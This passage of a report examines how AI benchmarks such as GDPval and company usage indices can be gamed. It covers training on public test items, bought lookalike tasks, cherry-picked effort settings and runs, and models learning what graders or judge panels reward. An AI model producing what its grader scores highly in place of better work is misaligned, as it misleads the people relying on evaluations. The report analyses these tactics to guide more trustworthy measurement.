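Respondents also said that AI could do a larger share of their work than observed exposure suggests for their occupations. Anthropic points out that workers don't all do every task listed for their occupation, and that the survey overrepresents heavy users. The two measures also differ, since respondents estimated what AI could do entirely on its own, while observed exposure reflects what people have used Claude for. People with at least 15 years' experience gave estimates about 10 points lower than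 people in their first year did. They may know more about the hard parts of the job, or they may have delegated less and so seen less of what AI can do.

Workers report less automation in their AI use than chat logs show. In interviews, 1,250 workers described their use as 65 percent augmentation and 35 percent automation, AIgazine reports. Claude's chat logs from August 2025 were split almost evenly between the two. Workers may like to think they are in charge, or the logs may miss the editing they do later.

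Surveys are better than usage data for finding out how many people use a tool. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) found that 81 percent of 1,260 social scientists had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20 percent had adopted coding agents. A small group of agent users can produce a large share of all sessions, so usage data alone could make agents seem standard in the field.

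Surveys can show whether AI is replacing work or adding to it. Anthropic's engineers and researchers said in a survey that they used Claude in 60 percent of their work, and that 27 percent of the work it helped with would not otherwise have been done. A usage index does not distinguish those extra tasks from work that a person used to do.

Most of these surveys come from AI companies and reach people who already use AI, so they share some of the logs' bias. Outside researchers have had limited ways to check the results. In 2026, Anthropic let three research groups design their own studies of Claude usage (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). The groups analyzed the results themselves, but Anthropic collected the data and gave them only aggregate results, so they could not read conversations to check whether the labels were right.

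## How benchmarks and usage indices can be gamed

Suppose a developer trains a model on legal work, and its score on a lease-drafting test rises by ten points. The model may now draft better leases in general. It may instead have learned only what this test's graders look for, and still draft unfamiliar kinds of leases no better than before. Or it may write the same clauses in a neater document. Readers can't tell from the score alone which of these happened. Developers can also raise a published score without changing the model, by choosing which results to report.

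### Training on the test

The requests and reference files for 220 GDPval items are public. EvalScope, a software package for testing models, also directs users to public rubrics and the experts' work products. A developer could therefore train a model on all of this material. If the model memorized every expert's work product, it could reproduce them exactly. Graders would presumably call each comparison a tie, which would give the model a win-or-tie rate of 100 percent.

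*ARCANE* (2025), a study in which a manager agent learns to write rubrics that guide other agents, trained on 175 of GDPval's 220 public items and, following standard practice, evaluated on a separate 44. If a developer trained on the same 175 and then published a score for all 220, it would have trained on about four-fifths of the test. There seems to be no published evidence that a leading AI company has done this.

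Test items can also end up in training data by accident, because developers collect much of it from public sources. This happened with SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether models can fix faults in open-source software. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. Models that had seen a problem were also more likely to pass. Nobody appears to have published a similar check for GDPval, such as asking models to reproduce the experts' files.

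Another warning sign would be a model that does much better on public tasks than on private ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro fits this pattern on the leaderboards of Artificial Analysis:

| Model | GDPval-AA v2.1 (public tasks) | AA-Briefcase v1.1 (private tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 (3rd) | 1672 (12th) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max effort) | 1767 (9th) | 1669 (13th) |
| Kimi's lead | 89 | 3 |

An 89-point lead means that Kimi would win about 63 percent of comparisons with Fable 5.1, while a three-point lead means it would win about half. But this difference is weak evidence that Kimi was trained on the test. AA-Briefcase agents have to search through far more files and have no internet access, so Kimi may be worse at that kind of work. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, showed no such gap. In July 2026, it came second on the private tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), and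 third on the public ones, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

### Training on similar tasks

Developers can also buy tasks that resemble GDPval's. The data company Appen sells *GDPVal Tasks*, a set of 600 expert-written "GDPval-style" tasks priced by the number of steps. The license is non-exclusive, so competing developers could buy the same ones. Snorkel AI publishes GDPval+, an extended edition with longer and more interactive tasks. Both companies describe their tasks as evaluation tasks, but a buyer could train on them.

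The effect of such training is better documented. In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi-K2.7, an open-weight model, on 1,465 tasks from a collection owned by their employer, Surge AI. Each task has a long professional document, a question and a rubric. In the first round, the model learned to answer more like a copy of itself that had seen written feedback on an earlier attempt. In the next two rounds, GPT-5.4 Mini graded the model's answers against the rubrics, and training reinforced the answers with higher grades.

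The researchers then tested the model on GDPval and on GDP.pdf, Surge's public benchmark of 100 questions about long documents:

| Model | GDP.pdf: tasks with every criterion met | GDPval: mean rubric score | GDPval: tasks with no credit | GDPval: tasks with at least 90% of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.0% | 0.571 | 54 of 220 | 43 |
| After round 1 | 13.0% | 0.742 | 10 | 55 |
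| After round 2 | 24.5% | 0.703 | 29 | 72 |
| After round 3 | – | 0.746 | 10 | 53 |

None of the GDP.pdf questions were in the training set, but Surge produced both, so the model may have partly learned the company's style of question. The GDPval results are better evidence of real improvement. OpenAI wrote those tasks, and they require an agent to use tools and produce files, which the training never involved. In the four GDPval sectors with no counterpart in the training data, the share of tasks on which the model earned at least 90 percent of the points rose from 20.0 to 33.7 percent after round 2.

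The improvement was narrower than the average suggests. Among tasks that earned any credit, the mean score rose only from about 0.76 before training to 0.78 after round 3. Most of the gain came from fewer tasks earning no credit. In some of the original model's zero-credit attempts, it had worked out a complete answer but never saved it to a file. Saving the answer makes the model more useful to users but doesn't improve its analysis.

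GPT-5.4 Mini also graded the GDPval work, so the trained model could have learned to produce what that grader scores highly. This can't explain most of the rise in the average score, because it had already reached 0.742 after the first round, which used no grades from GPT-5.4 Mini. Human grades on a sample of the work would show how much of the later change people would notice.

Developers can also generate training tasks instead of buying them. *WorkGenesis* (2026) uses a language model to create occupational tasks for training agents, and reports that its trained model beat the much larger DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview on GDPval, APEX-Agents and JobBench. Because these benchmarks have different makers, the gains are less likely to be test-specific than gains on a single benchmark would be.

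### Better-looking documents

When OpenAI tested GPT-5 on GDPval, more than half of the model's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86 percent of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt to fix this, instructing the model to turn every page or slide into an image, look for cut-off or overlapping text, and repeat the checks after each correction. They also recommended fonts, banned a type of hyphen that some computers display badly, and limited the accompanying message to four sentences.

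The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64 percent. Agents inspected their own files as images in 97 percent of cases, up from 15 percent. Win rates in comparisons by human experts rose by about five percentage points. The paper attributes these changes to the prompt. But the researchers also let the agent fetch web pages and had a GPT-5 judge pick the best of four attempts, so it is unclear how much the prompt contributed by itself.

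Most of this is not gaming. A client would be right to reject a report full of black squares, and anyone who uses GPT-5 could give it the same instructions, or pay for four drafts and keep the best. But one instruction fits the test more than the work. The prompt forbids links to the submitted files because the viewing interface doesn't support them. The changes also didn't make GPT-5 any better at law or accounting. If a developer used this prompt with its own model but not with a rival's, readers could mistake the effect of an hour of prompt writing for a difference in ability.

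Presentation is a problem when it hides weak content, especially if the model used as a judge favors the same tidy headings as the developer. One remedy is to score presentation separately, as Artificial Analysis does on AA-Briefcase, so that readers who care mainly about the analysis can ignore that score. When the benchmark launched in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 tied for first on presentation, although Claude Fable 5 led overall.

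### Choosing what to report

Several kinds of result go by the name GDPval:

| Source | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 220 | Share of wins or ties against experts' work, judged by experts |
| Artificial Analysis | 220 | Elo rating against other models, judged by models |
| Mehta and colleagues | 220 | Share of rubric points, judged by one model |
| *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* | 201 | Share of rubric criteria or points |
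| *SkillGym* | 220 | Elo rating from a different evaluation pipeline |

*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) leaves out 19 of the 220 tasks, all of which involve media such as audio and video. A model that scored 0.70 on the other 201 and zero on those 19 would score 0.64 on the full set. The paper tests every model on the same 201 tasks, so its own comparisons are fair, but its scores are not comparable with results for all 220. *SkillGym* (2026) labels its ratings GDPval-AA v2, the name of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, but calculates them with a pipeline based on NVIDIA software. Both papers disclose these choices, but the numbers can mislead readers when someone copies them into a chart without the explanation.

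Scores also depend heavily on the effort setting, which controls how long a model works on a problem. On GDPval-AA, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 1830 at maximum effort and 1753 at the next setting down. That 77-point difference is larger than the gap between first and seventh place. In OpenAI's tests, more effort raised GPT-5's win rate by up to 6.1 points. A developer can therefore make its model look better by comparing it at its highest setting with a rival at a lower one.

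How ties are counted can make an even larger difference. Epoch AI notes that the public GDPval leaderboard gives both a win rate and a rate that includes ties. For GPT-5.2, these were 49.8 and 70.9 percent, so a company could truthfully report either that its model beats professionals about half the time or that it matches or beats them about 70 percent of the time.

Researchers can also raise a benchmark score by leaving out bad runs. Mehta and colleagues ran the final version of their model on GDPval three times and excluded two runs because roughly 40 percent of their attempts had ended after a single message with no work done. If those attempts earned nothing and the rest averaged 0.746, the excluded runs would have scored about 0.45, below the untrained model. The researchers disclosed the exclusion, and the fault may have been technical, but an employer using the model would still have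 to deal with such failures.

A developer could also try several set-ups and publish only the best result, which outsiders would find hard to detect. Suppose five set-ups are equally good, but chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of three points. The best of the five scores will be about 3.5 points too high on average.

A company can also drop a benchmark from its announcements, as OpenAI did with GDPval-AA when it launched GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5 had outranked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the July ratings. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid another unflattering comparison, or it may have moved on to harder tests.

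### Discretion in usage indices

A company that publishes a usage index chooses which conversations to sample, how to categorize them and what counts as augmentation. It could easily make these choices to get a particular result, though there seems to be no evidence that Anthropic, Microsoft or OpenAI has done so.

Anthropic's first index reported 57 percent augmentation and 43 percent automation. It counted feedback loops, such as repeated debugging, as automation. If feedback loops made up 15 percent of the conversations, moving them to augmentation would change the split to 72 percent augmentation and 28 percent automation. So if Anthropic wanted to show that Claude helps workers instead of replacing them, this choice worked against it.

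Outsiders can check some of these decisions. Anthropic releases figures by task, which Demirer et al. and Lee et al. used in their own studies. The figures let researchers regroup the categories, give more weight to well-paid occupations or compare one edition with the next. OpenAI and Microsoft have published classifier instructions, so researchers can run them on public conversations and compare the labels with human judgments.

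These checks do not show whether the company labeled its own conversations correctly or left out an important group of customers. Outsiders also cannot recover tasks that had too few conversations to be published. An independent auditor could label a sample of the original conversations inside the company and, to keep the chats private, publish only how often its labels matched the company's.

### Who builds the measures

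AI companies want their models to look capable and run many of the tests themselves, though this doesn't make the results false. OpenAI was not seeking only good publicity when it published GDPval, since the paper ranks Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 first, ahead of every OpenAI model, and gives savings estimates far below the company's launch claims. But OpenAI also holds the unreleased items and decides which later results to announce.

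Data companies have a different incentive, which is to sell training data. Developers have a reason to buy more of it if a benchmark shows that leading models fail at professional work, and to buy from a particular vendor if training on that vendor's tasks then raises scores. Surge has produced both kinds of evidence. GDP.pdf includes only tasks that at least two leading models failed when Surge collected them, so its low scores partly reflect that selection. The training experiment shows how much Surge's other tasks can help.

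Vendors have access to the professionals needed to write good tests, so excluding vendors would leave researchers with fewer realistic tests. Vendors' claims are more convincing when another organization runs the test, as Artificial Analysis does with GDP.pdf.

Artificial Analysis also has ties to the AI industry, although it does not develop the models it ranks. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* discloses that the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng has invested in Artificial Analysis. Its index also includes tests from companies that sell related products. Besides Surge's GDP.pdf, it uses a workflow test from Zapier, which sells automation software, and a programming test from Cognition, which sells a coding agent.

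### Private tests and their costs

Artificial Analysis changed its Intelligence Index several times in 2026, partly to make it harder to game. The index combines several benchmarks into one score. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of held-out test sets, whose questions or answers are private, and said this would make the results harder for developers to game. The Code reproduces an announcement that version 4.3 adds more held-out test sets for the same reason.

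| Version | Released in 2026 | Weight of tests with private questions or answers | GDPval-AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | June | 20% | Included |
| 4.2 | September | 40% | 10% of the index |
| 4.3 | September | 45% | 10% of the index |
| 5.0 | October | 60% | Removed |

The last two percentages in the third column are sums of weights from Artificial Analysis's published methodology. Artificial Analysis gives no reason in its version history for removing GDPval-AA. It probably considered the fact that the tasks were public, but that can't have been decisive, because version 5.0 kept GDP.pdf and other public tests. GDPval-AA may also have become less useful because the leading models' ratings overlapped.

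Private questions prevent the simplest form of cheating, but they do not stop developers from training on similar work. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, Artificial Analysis has to send the questions there to test it, and the developer could in principle save them. Rules on customer data may forbid this, but an outsider would struggle to detect it.

The larger drawback is that private tests are harder to audit. Hua and colleagues found faults in 13 of the 25 public APEX-SWE tasks they examined because they could read the test code. Nobody outside Artificial Analysis and its partners can do the same for the full set of AA-Briefcase tasks. The company publishes its prompts and a small example set, so some checking is possible, but a wrong rubric in the private set could lower a good model's score for months without anyone noticing.

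Using a panel of judges reduces what a developer gains by tailoring a model to any one of them. But Artificial Analysis publishes the names of its judges, so a developer could use the same models to grade outputs during training and train on their shared preferences. Changing the judges occasionally, as the company did in September, makes this harder, but it also makes old and new ratings harder to compare.

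Human baselines show whether a high-ranking model is better than a professional, which a ranking of models alone can't do. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reset the GDPval-AA scale so that human experts' performance equaled 1000. The July ratings imply expected scores against the experts of about 94 percent for GPT-5.5 and 45 percent for a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI had reported win-or-tie rates of 84.9 and 67.3 percent for the same models, so results from different judges and harnesses can disagree even with a human baseline. In September, Artificial Analysis replaced the human reference point with a DeepSeek model.

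Replacing old tasks makes memorizing them less useful and keeps a test hard enough to distinguish between new models. It also makes it impossible to track progress across versions, unless the builder runs some models on both.

It would be better to publish some items, keep similar ones private, and report a separate score for each set. If a model did much better on the public items, that would be strong evidence that it had improved only on the test. OpenAI could do this with GDPval now, since it has released only 220 of the 1,320 items. It would need to confirm that the two sets are equally difficult, perhaps by testing models that predate the public items' release, and let an outside organization run the private part.
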